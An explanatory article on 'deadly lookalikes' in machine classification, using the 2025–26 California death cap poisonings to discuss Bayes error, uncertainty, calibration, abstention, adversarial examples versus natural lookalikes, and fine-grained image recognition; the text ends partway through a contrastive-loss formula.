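# Naturally occurring deadly lookalikes in machine classification

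## What a deadly lookalike is

A deadly lookalike is a dangerous thing that closely resembles a harmless one, such as a poisonous mushroom that looks like an edible species, a melanoma that looks like a mole, or a tablet of one drug that looks like a tablet of another. People confuse such things, and so do the machine-learning systems that identify them from photographs.

People in Northern California made this kind of error repeatedly between November 2025 and March 2026. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 patients who developed signs of amatoxin poisoning after eating foraged mushrooms. Amatoxins enter liver cells and stop them from making protein. Cooking does not destroy the toxins, and the first symptoms often appear more than six hours after the meal. Thirty-two of the patients recovered, three needed a liver transplant and four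 died. The state's poison control system usually receives reports of fewer than five suspected cases a year. By 19 May 2026, the California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* page listed 50 cases, including four deaths and at least four transplants.

Many of the patients had foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. One of the dead, a 49-year-old man, had eaten mushrooms like those he used to eat in Mexico. The physician Thomas Duffy explains in *Toxic Fungi of Western North America* why that experience can mislead. The death cap (*Amanita phalloides*), the species that causes the most deaths, has a greenish cap and is absent or exceedingly rare in Mexico. Mexico's own deadly amanitas are typically white, and people there commonly eat several of the edible ones. In Laos and Thailand, markets sell edible amanitas that look somewhat like death caps, with pale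 caps that can have a yellowish-brown centre.

The case is typical in that the two kinds of mushroom look almost the same, but one mistake is far more harmful than the other. A picker who throws away an edible mushroom loses part of a meal, while one who keeps a death cap may die. A single death cap often contains more than a lethal dose, according to the case report *Diagnosis and Management of Amanita Phalloides Toxicity*, and amatoxin poisoning kills 10 to 20% of patients even with treatment. The case is also typical in that nobody disguised the mushrooms. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone deliberately alters to make a model misclassify it, without changing its true class.

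### Features, and the one that is missing

A classifier is any rule that assigns a class to a thing based on a description of it. The items in the description, such as cap colour or stem length, are called features. A lookalike pair is a harmless class and a dangerous class whose members often look nearly the same in the features available, so two species can form a lookalike pair in one setting and not in another. Duffy gives an example involving the coccora, an edible Californian amanita. In daylight, a picker can see that a coccora has one thick white patch on its cap, grooves at the cap's edge and a thick sac (the volva) around the foot of its stem, while a death cap has several thin patches or none, and a thin volva that often collapses. One very experienced picker kept gathering coccoras as darkness fell and took a death cap along with them. The picker's party ate a few of the mushrooms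 that night and found the death cap the next day among those left over.

The missing feature varies with the subject. A photograph of a mushroom usually shows the colour and shape of the cap but not the colour of the spores, which distinguishes the edible, pink-spored *Volvariella* from a pale deadly amanita. A picker can see the spore colour only by leaving the cap on paper for up to a day. A photograph of a skin lesion shows colour, outline and surface, but not the cells a pathologist would examine under a microscope. A picture of a tablet shows its colour, shape and any letters stamped on it, but not the drug inside. A phishing page imitates a real login page to collect passwords. Its layout, text and web address are visible, but the identity of whoever receives the password is often hidden. Phishing fits the description "no attacker" less well than the others, since somebody builds the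 copy, but the builder targets the visitor, and the page does its harm whether or not a classifier examines it.

### One feature and a 31% error

Suppose that cap colour, scored on a single scale, is the only feature. The scores of edible specimens follow a bell curve with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.1. The scores of deadly specimens follow a bell curve with mean 0.55 and the same standard deviation, and the two kinds are equally common. These numbers are invented to make every quantity easy to compute.

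The posterior probability of a class is its probability once the input has been seen. Bayes' rule calculates it from the base rate, which is how common the class is among the cases met, and from how often the class produces the observed score. When the base rates are equal, only how often each class produces the score matters, and the odds that a cap with score *x* is deadly rather than edible are e^(10(*x* − 0.5)). The probability that a cap is deadly is therefore 27% at a score of 0.40, 50% at 0.50, and 73% at 0.60.

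A rule that aims to be wrong as seldom as possible picks the class with the higher posterior, so its boundary lies at 0.50. An edible specimen falls on the wrong side whenever its score is more than half a standard deviation above the edible mean, which happens 31% of the time. By symmetry 31% of the deadly specimens fall on the wrong side as well. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, give the general formula. For two equally common bell-shaped classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the lowest possible error is

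1 − Φ(|μ₁ − μ₂| / 2σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Here that is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 30.9%. This floor is the Bayes error: the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the given features.

A boundary at 0.50 gives equal weight to accepting a deadly mushroom and rejecting an edible one, which no forager would do. Lowering the boundary lets through fewer deadly mushrooms but rejects more edible ones. To let through only 1% of the deadly ones, it has to drop to about 0.32, where it rejects 91% of the edible ones.

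### Why more photographs do not lower it

A learner that does not know the two means has to estimate them from labelled photographs. With ten photographs of each kind, a boundary halfway between the estimated means will typically miss 0.50 by about 0.02, which raises the error from 30.9% to 31.2%. Thousands of photographs bring the miss close to zero and the error close to 30.9%. More photographs cannot lower the error further, because they do not reduce the overlap between the two curves. Photographing the same cap again does not help either, because the spread in this example comes from real differences between mushrooms and not from camera noise, so ten shots of one cap all yield the same score.

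A larger model has the same minimum error. Theisen and colleagues prove that the Bayes error does not change under any invertible transformation of the features, so no recoding of the colour score can lower it. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) point out in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that further training or a larger model is unlikely to help once a system is close to its optimum.

Outside invented examples, nobody knows the exact Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, because computing it requires full knowledge of how the data arise. One way to estimate it is to use soft labels, which are probabilities in place of a plain "edible" or "deadly". If each case comes with its true posterior, the Bayes error is the average, over cases, of the smaller of the two class probabilities. Researchers have obtained soft labels by asking many people to label each item and averaging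 the answers. This seems risky for lookalikes, because ten annotators may all call the same photograph of a death cap edible, and their agreement would make a hard case count as an easy one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data or a better model would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain because of the features themselves. In the colour example, the 0.3 points of error separating the ten-photograph learner from the best rule are epistemic, and the remaining 30.9 are aleatoric.

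A mushroom either contains amatoxin or does not, so aleatoric uncertainty about whether it does comes from how the mushroom is described, not from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have a meaning only relative to a chosen set of features, classes and models. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features per sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Adding features typically raises epistemic uncertainty, however, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

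More training data does not always reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which a hidden coin toss fixes the labels in one region, but every training example comes from another region, where the labels carry no information about the toss. A single observation in the first region would remove all the uncertainty about it, but no number of further examples from the second would reduce that uncertainty. The uncertainty is not aleatoric, because it comes from ignorance of the toss and not from the features.

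Foragers who learned their mushrooms in Mexico were in a similar position. The death cap hardly grows there, so another ten years of picking would have taught them very little about it. They might have learned a good deal more from one labelled specimen in a Californian park. The value of a photograph collection likewise depends on where the photographs come from as well as how many there are.

### Base rates and calibration

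Assuming equal numbers of edible and deadly specimens simplifies the arithmetic, but the numbers are rarely equal in the woods. The table gives the posterior probability that a cap is deadly for the same five colour scores at three base rates.

| Cap colour score | 1 in 2 deadly | 1 in 10 deadly | 1 in 100 deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 27% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
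| 0.60 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |

Base rates differ between places and can change between seasons. The California Department of Public Health reported that during the outbreak, death caps and the similarly toxic western destroying angel (*Amanita ocreata*) grew in unprecedented numbers and in areas where people do not usually find them. In those areas, a cap of a given colour was therefore more likely to be deadly than it would have been the year before.

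When the dangerous class is rare, the plain error rate is misleading. If 1 in 100 specimens is deadly, the rule with the fewest errors puts its boundary at about 0.96, beyond practically every specimen, and so classifies practically everything as edible. It is wrong only 1% of the time, but it misses practically every deadly mushroom. For such data, Ushio and colleagues prefer measures like the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates within each class. A rule that classifies everything as edible has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

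A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns a 73% chance of "deadly" to many mushrooms, about 73% of them are deadly. A calibrated classifier can still make many mistakes. The posteriors in the colour example are perfectly calibrated, but the best rule that uses them still errs on 31% of specimens. A classifier can also lose its calibration when it is used somewhere new. A model that fits the first column of the table would give a cap at 0.60 a 73% chance of being deadly, even in a wood where the true chance is 2.7%. The opposite shift is more dangerous, because a model calibrated in an ordinary year understates the risk in a year when death caps are much more common. Some systems are poorly calibrated from the start. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) describes severe overconfidence in multimodal language models,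 the kind used in chatbots that accept pictures.

### Declining to answer

The confusable region is the set of inputs for which both the harmless and the dangerous class are plausible. Its size depends on how probable a class must be to count as plausible, and that threshold should be low when the class is deadly. If a 1% chance of death is enough, every cap above 0.04 in the colour example with equal base rates could be deadly, which is nearly all of them.

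A classifier can abstain on such inputs, which means it declines to give a class. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) formalises abstention as one extra output alongside the ordinary classes, which the system returns when, for instance, its highest class probability falls below a set threshold. The idea goes back at least to 1970, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work on it. The survey separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs that lie where the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A cap at 0.50 calls for ambiguity rejection. A death cap shown to a model trained only on Mexican mushrooms calls for novelty rejection, but the model may well not abstain, because the features it measures can place the death cap among the edible species in its training data.

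## How lookalikes differ from adversarial examples

The alteration that produces an adversarial example is usually small. With photographs, it is often a faint pattern of pixel noise that people cannot see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the usual formal definition. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input that it classifies correctly, and ε (epsilon) the largest change the adversary may make. An adversarial example is then an input *x′* for which

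‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The double bars stand for the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any one pixel. The definition relies on the assumption that changes this small never alter the true class, so *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*), where *O*(*x*) is the true class of *x* as an all-knowing "oracle" would give it.

Lookalikes violate that assumption. An edible mushroom *x*₁ and a deadly one *x*₂ can be so similar that

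‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ε and *O*(*x*₁) ≠ *O*(*x*₂),

although nobody has altered either of them. A classifier that gives both the same class gets one of them wrong. The adversarial error is therefore a change of output without a change of class, while this error is a change of class without a change of output.

To resist adversarial examples, a model should give the same answer for every input within ε of *x*, but it then cannot distinguish *x* from a lookalike within that distance. Suppose an edible mushroom cap has a colour score of 0.48 and a deadly one has a score of 0.52. A model that correctly labels the edible cap and gives the same answer for everything within 0.05 of it will also call the deadly cap edible.

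Lookalikes and adversarial examples also differ in what counts as the truth. Tramèr and colleagues used a panel of people as the oracle for handwritten digits, which is reasonable because a digit is whatever people read it as. Whether a mushroom is deadly does not depend on what people see in its photograph. The oracle in the definition also returns a single class for each input, but no oracle can do this for a colour score of 0.50 because edible and deadly specimens share that score.

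### An adversary in the colour example

Suppose an adversary can shift the colour score of any cap by 0.05. To cause as many errors as possible, the adversary raises the scores of edible caps and lowers those of deadly ones. Both bell curves then centre on 0.50, so half the specimens of each kind fall on the wrong side of the boundary and the error rises from 31% to 50%. Moving the boundary would not help, because the curves now coincide and the score no longer distinguishes edible caps from deadly ones.

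Only 19 of those 50 percentage points come from adversarial examples in the strict sense. These are the edible caps that scored between 0.45 and 0.50 and the deadly caps that scored between 0.50 and 0.55, all of which the model classified correctly until someone coloured them. Washing the colouring off would bring the error back down to 31%, but no further, because edible and deadly caps still overlap in their natural colour.

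### Features that a model leaves unused

Besides overlap, a model might confuse two lookalikes because its output does not depend on the feature that separates them, even though that feature is visible in the photograph. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when a change to the input changes its true class.

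To study it, they built an image classifier that could run backwards. The network turns a picture into a long list of numbers without losing any information. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it uses 1,000 of those numbers to choose the class and does not use the rest. The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one picture with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. The new picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was reasonably accurate for its time, with an error of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 28.7% for the widely used VGG19. A similar attack also worked on an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

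Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training. Minimizing it requires a network to extract enough information to predict the label, but not to use every feature that bears on the class. To demonstrate this, they took MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and added to each training image a single pixel whose position gave away the digit. A ResNet, a standard network, then classified the training images perfectly. On test images without the pixel, it got 74% wrong, although the digits were just as legible. In a second version, each digit had its own background texture in training and a random one in testing, and the error was 88%.

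Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to remove class information from those numbers. With the same architecture, this lowered the error from 57% to 35% in the pixel test and from 74% to 60% in the texture test.

A collection of mushroom photographs could easily contain a cue like the extra pixel. If most pictures of edible species show them in a basket and most pictures of death caps show them in the ground, a model can score well by using only the background. It may then misclassify a death cap in a basket even when the volva is visible. That error is epistemic, since better-chosen photographs or different training would remove it. So a model's failure on a lookalike does not prove that the picture lacked the information needed to identify it.

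### When robustness removes the difference

The most common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples during training and teach the model to give them their original labels. This can do harm when the inputs are lookalikes, as Tramèr and colleagues explain using ε\*, the size of the smallest change that would move an input into another class. If developers train for changes smaller than ε\*, the model may still err after a larger change that doesn't alter the class. If they train for changes larger than ε\*, the model learns to give the original label to some inputs whose class has changed.

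The dilemma would disappear if some measure of distance always placed members of the same class closer together than members of different classes. Pixel distance doesn't do this. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance without changing what it shows, while erasing the fine grooves at the edge of a coccora's cap might alter very few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a suitable measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

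They also tested the argument on MNIST, by changing digits to try to make people read them as other digits. An automatic method found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

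The researchers then gave these images to a model with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the model was guaranteed to give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatic examples, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the changes had turned the digit into a different one.

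On images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained one never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this kind of error than undefended ones.

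An over-robust model can still score well on the MNIST test set, because few of its digits are halfway between a 3 and a 5. I think this is the most worrying part of the result for mushroom classification.

A collection of clear photographs of typical specimens has the same kind of gap, so a model could ignore the features that separate the difficult specimens and still score almost as well in testing. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images reduced the problem on MNIST, but models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

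### What adversarial training costs in accuracy

MNIST is unusual because in 2020 it was the only image task on which models could resist such large changes. For photographs, developers train models to resist much smaller changes, and the evidence concerns accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models, nearly all matched exactly or approximately by architecture. Adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten broad classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 narrower classes. With exact matches only, the losses were 7.9 and 14.0 points. On ImageNet, where the permitted change was half as large as on the CIFAR sets, the loss was 8.5 points.

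The difference between the two CIFAR sets is consistent with finer distinctions suffering more, but it is weak evidence because CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training pictures per class, and neither set was designed around closely related species. More direct evidence comes from *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021), whose six datasets include 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, but training on natural perturbations did not, and it raised accuracy on four of the six datasets.

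Average accuracy can also hide which classes lose the most. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) studies hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point. After adversarial training, classifiers mislabeled examples from several classes as one dominant class, which was "meadows" in one dataset. If the dominant class in a mushroom identifier were a common edible species, a modest loss of accuracy could be very dangerous. But the same study didn't find this pattern in ordinary optical satellite images, so it may not extend to photographs of mushrooms.

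The drawbacks of adversarial training can be reduced. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports that better labelling during training improved accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, compared with standard adversarial training, and reduced the imbalance between classes.

Sometimes one change to a model helps with both problems. In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) attacked networks that identify birds and found that black-footed albatrosses were readily misclassified as another species of albatross. One network relied mainly on the beak, which looks similar in both species, so a very small change to the image was enough to cause the error. Nakka and Salzmann then trained a network to keep the distinctive features of different classes far apart in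 its internal representation. It resisted attacks about as well as adversarially trained networks, and they report no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The same separation should also help with lookalikes, provided that the picture shows some difference between them.

Standard adversarial training seems like a poor choice for a mushroom identifier that nobody is attacking, because it reduces accuracy on real mushrooms to protect against attacks.

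### Photographs that people get right

Some errors involve neither an adversary nor a lookalike. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) presented ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that models misclassify and people usually do not. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, deleted those that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly, and hand-picked clear ones from the rest. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs and kept 80. ImageNet-A was almost as hard for networks that were not used in the selection. DenseNet-121, for example, classified about 2% of the pictures correctly, whereas ordinary networks score 90% or more on standard photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%.

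Many of the errors occurred because the networks relied on colour, texture or background. They associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. They also classified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left lookalikes out of ImageNet-A because they wanted every error to be egregious. They considered mistaking a Persian cat for a candle more telling than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. Since people get about 90% of the pictures right, the Bayes error on ImageNet-A is at most about 10%, and better models can avoid most of the errors. Even at the time, pretraining on ten times as much data raised one network's accuracy from 2% to 11%, and a newer architecture with a different training recipe reached 28%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 2.2% to 1.7%.

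| | Adversarial example | ImageNet-A photograph | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has someone altered the input? | Yes | No | No |
| Can people tell the class from the picture? | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| What lowers the error? | Resistance to small changes | Better models and training data | Using a feature that differs, or obtaining one |

### Are adversarial errors just ordinary errors?

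Two studies suggest that adversarial examples are less special than they appear. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. But a deliberate search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

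The explanation lies in the geometry. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so a patch of errors covering even 1% of the surface comes close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*,

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ. With an error rate of 1% and 500 dimensions, that is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The bound holds for any model, so on this task the only way to push the errors further away is to make fewer of them.

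Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a similar relationship in real image classifiers. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to a picture and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the model got wrong. If the boundary between the classes is flat, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away from the original picture. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23. In a picture of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. The networks they tested followed the formula closely, so a model that errs on 1% of noisy copies probably has an adversarial example very near the original.

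These findings make adversarial errors harder to distinguish from a model's other mistakes, but they have little bearing on lookalikes, because neither study includes overlapping classes like those in the colour example. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so the Bayes error of that task is zero, and a simpler network trained on the same amount of data solved it perfectly. Ford and colleagues assume throughout that a noisy picture keeps the true class of the original.

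It is also unclear how far the sphere result applies to real pictures. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. Geometry alone therefore does not require errors to be as close as the network's were. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

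The location of the errors supports distinguishing lookalikes from adversarial examples. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the pictures difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only adversarial pictures that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained tended to lie near the true boundary and resemble ordinary errors on difficult pictures. So an adversary can also exploit pictures near the boundary, but most adversarial errors lie elsewhere. The division is not perfectly sharp. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial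 examples that exploit real features of the data from those that exploit bugs in a model, and suggests that the two lie on a continuous spectrum.

The errors also differ in how often people encounter them. The sphere network errs on fewer than one in 10 million random points, but an adversary who searches for errors can find one near almost any point. The same error rate would be excellent for identifying mushrooms in a wood, where nobody is searching for errors. A test on a representative sample of mushrooms will therefore show how often a model fails on lookalikes, but it may show almost nothing about how easily someone could attack the model.

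### Deceivers who are not attacking the classifier

Phishing pages and counterfeit pills are harder to categorize, because somebody made them look harmless. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Under this definition, the size of the change is irrelevant, and the attacker doesn't need to start from an existing input. Spammers, for instance, compose images from scratch to get past filters.

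On this definition, a phishing page is not necessarily an adversarial example, because its maker may never have thought about an automatic detector. The same is true of a counterfeit tablet stamped with the letters of a genuine product to fool the buyer. If a detector also fails on either one, it has failed on a manufactured lookalike.

One can object that the deceiver does attack a classifier, namely the person. The same paper points out that adversarial inputs are not unique to machine learning, since camouflage and disguises deceive people too. A detector that relies on the same logo, layout or stamp as the customer is likely to make the same mistake, even if the deceiver didn't know the detector existed.

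Both descriptions seem defensible, and the choice between them doesn't matter when a detector first encounters a copied page. The page has the same features and the same posterior probability of being harmful whatever its maker intended. Intent matters later, because a deceiver who learns that the detector is blocking the page can change it.

### Once the deceiver adapts

Suppose the colour scores describe tablets instead of mushrooms, with genuine ones centred on 0.45 and counterfeits on 0.55. A counterfeiter has no reason to make genuine tablets look fake, so only the counterfeits' scores change. If a better coating lowers those scores by 0.05, the share of counterfeits accepted as genuine at the 0.50 boundary rises from 31% to 50%. The detector still rejects 31% of the genuine tablets, so the average error is now 40.4%. The defender can retrain the detector and move the boundary to the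 new midpoint, 0.475, but this lowers the average error only to 40.1%. After one more improvement of the same size, the two distributions coincide and colour can no longer distinguish counterfeits from genuine tablets.

As Gilmer, Adams and colleagues explain, a deceiver who ignores the detector produces copies that follow a stable pattern, so the defender can collect samples and train on them, as with mushrooms. If the deceiver adjusts the copies to the detector, there is no stable pattern to learn. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner have already defeated many published methods for detecting adversarial examples this way. The deceiver does not need to know how the detector works. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists guess-and-check among the known attacks, in which the attacker tries inputs that seem likely to fool the model and keeps those that do.

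Attackers can change their phishing pages after a detector is trained, which undermines measurements that are sound for mushrooms. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot observe in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that machine learning has traditionally assumed a benign environment, which rules out an adversary who changes the mix of inputs after training. A detector's accuracy, calibration and estimated Bayes error on last month's phishing pages may not hold for next month's. Death caps can also become more common or spread to new places, but not in response to an identification app. Unlike a mushroom, an attacker can also exploit a rare error on purpose, by finding one phishing page that passes the detector and sending it to a million people.

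A deceiver can easily copy a logo or a tablet's stamp, but cannot copy every feature of the real thing without giving up the fraud or removing the danger. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note that even an imperfect malware detector can remain useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change. The hardest to change are those that the deception depends on. A phishing page that sent the password only to the real bank would steal nothing, and a counterfeit tablet with the right dose of the right drug would not poison the buyer.

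## What fine-grained recognition can and cannot separate

Fine-grained recognition is the computer vision task of telling apart similar subclasses of one kind, such as species within a genus. A single class can vary widely in appearance, and members of different classes can look almost the same. *WeedNet* (Shen, Ayanlade and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that identifies 1,593 species of weed, gives examples of both. Horseweed changes its appearance completely between its leafy rosette and its flowering stage. Three species of foxtail grass differ mainly in the hairs on their leaves and the bristles on their seed heads.

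### Three causes of confusion

A model may mistake a death cap for an edible species because the photograph does not show the volva. It may also make the mistake when the volva is visible, because its output does not depend on the volva. Or the training set may contain death caps mislabelled as the edible species. Each cause has a different remedy: another photograph, a better model, or corrected labels.

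Experts can test whether the deciding feature is missing by trying to identify the species from the same picture at the size the model receives, with no other information. If they name the species reliably, the feature is there. If they succeed only with the full-size photograph, shrinking removed the feature, and a higher resolution should help. If they fail with both, the photograph probably lacks the feature, although a model might pick up a cue that people overlook. The correct answers must come from the specimen itself, such as its spores or DNA, rather than from someone's opinion of the photograph.

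If experts can tell the species apart from a picture and the model cannot, the picture contains information that the model is not using. A linear probe can help locate the fault. Researchers freeze the network, take the numbers it computes for each picture, and train a simple classifier, the probe, that only weights and adds them. If the probe separates the species, the network has recorded the difference and a later stage fails to use it.

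Experts can estimate how many labels are wrong by relabeling a random sample. Shen and colleagues did this for 84 weed species from Iowa, with 20 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife pictures. The experts found 51 wrong labels, a rate of about 3%. Many involved two species of the same genus, so the errors were concentrated among lookalikes. Experts can still miss errors when a photograph does not show the feature that distinguishes the species.

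Even a 3% error rate in the labels can matter. Suppose that 3% of the edible mushrooms in a training set are labeled "deadly" and 3% of the deadly ones are labeled "edible". A model that fits those labels perfectly will never put the chance of "deadly" below 3%, even for a mushroom that is certainly edible. A forager who rejects any mushroom that the model gives at least a 1% chance of being deadly would have to reject them all. Shen and colleagues argue that their model tolerates such errors because much of its training uses no labels. Training without labels protects the features the model learns, but the final stage still learns the species names from the same labels.

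### Looking closer at the picture

Most classifiers shrink a photograph before processing it, often to 224 pixels on each side. A phone photograph may be 4,032 pixels long, so shrinking it to 224 divides every length by 18. A groove 10 pixels wide at the edge of a coccora's cap then becomes about half a pixel wide and practically disappears. Shrinking the photograph to 384 pixels instead would leave the groove almost one pixel wide. If the cap takes up a quarter of the photograph's length, cropping to the cap before shrinking to 224 leaves the groove more than two pixels wide.

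Fine-grained systems have used cropping for over a decade. Early ones learned to find parts, such as a bird's head, from pictures in which people had marked those parts. Counterfactual attention learning (CAL), a method from 2021, finds useful regions without such marks. Its network processes the whole picture and produces attention maps, which are grids of weights showing where the useful details seem to be. The system crops the picture to the high-weight region, enlarges the crop and runs the network again. During training, the system also compares its prediction with one based on altered maps, so it learns to prefer regions that improve the prediction.

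CAL combines its attention maps with the network's features using a form of bilinear pooling, an older technique that records which features occur together. Ordinary average pooling loses this information. Suppose a network measures "white" and "thick" as 0 or 1 at two places on a cap. On one mushroom, the first place is both white and thick and the second is neither. On another, the first place is white but thin and the second is thick but not white. Both mushrooms average 0.5 for "white" and 0.5 for "thick". Bilinear pooling multiplies the two measurements at each place and adds the products, which gives 1 for the first mushroom and 0 for the second. In CAL, an attention map replaces one of the two measurements, so each sum describes the features of one part.

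*A Large-Scale Study on the Accuracy vs Cost Trade-offs* (Rios, Surya and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of these choices. It reports more than 2,000 experiments with nine backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn a picture into features, on 17 datasets of subjects including birds, cars, aircraft, food and soybean leaves. Two fairly recent designs, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, offered the best balance between accuracy and computing resources. Some larger networks were not accurate enough to justify the extra resources they used.

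Experiments on four of the datasets compared resolutions and training methods. Raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels improved accuracy by up to 26%, but could reduce it when the backbone stayed frozen. Fine-tuning, which adjusts all the network's weights to the new task, improved accuracy by up to 60% over a frozen backbone, and CAL added up to 54% more. These are the largest relative gains observed, and typical gains are smaller. A rise from 50% to 63% accuracy, for example, is a relative gain of 26%.

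The second look at a crop mattered less than the training. When Rios and colleagues trained a network with CAL but skipped the crop at test time, accuracy fell by at most 9%, while the number of pictures processed per second rose by up to 825%. Apparently, much of the benefit came from teaching the network which details to use, many of which it could then find in the uncropped picture.

### Training on the pairs that a model confuses

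Another approach changes the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Pairwise confusion, a method from 2018, takes two pictures of different classes and adds a penalty proportional to

‖*p*(*x*₁) − *p*(*x*₂)‖²,

where *p*(*x*) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for picture *x*. The penalty discourages the network from becoming certain because of an accident in one training picture, such as an unusual leaf in the background. This reduces memorization when the dataset is small. But it also pulls the probabilities for an edible and a deadly mushroom towards each other, so anyone who relies on those probabilities should check their calibration afterwards.

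Training with hard negatives pushes lookalikes apart instead. A negative is an example of a class that the model should reject, and a hard negative is one that closely resembles the target. A common contrastive loss for one target picture, one matching example and several negatives is

−log [ e^(*s*⁺/τ) / (e^(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ e^(*s*⁻/τ)) ],

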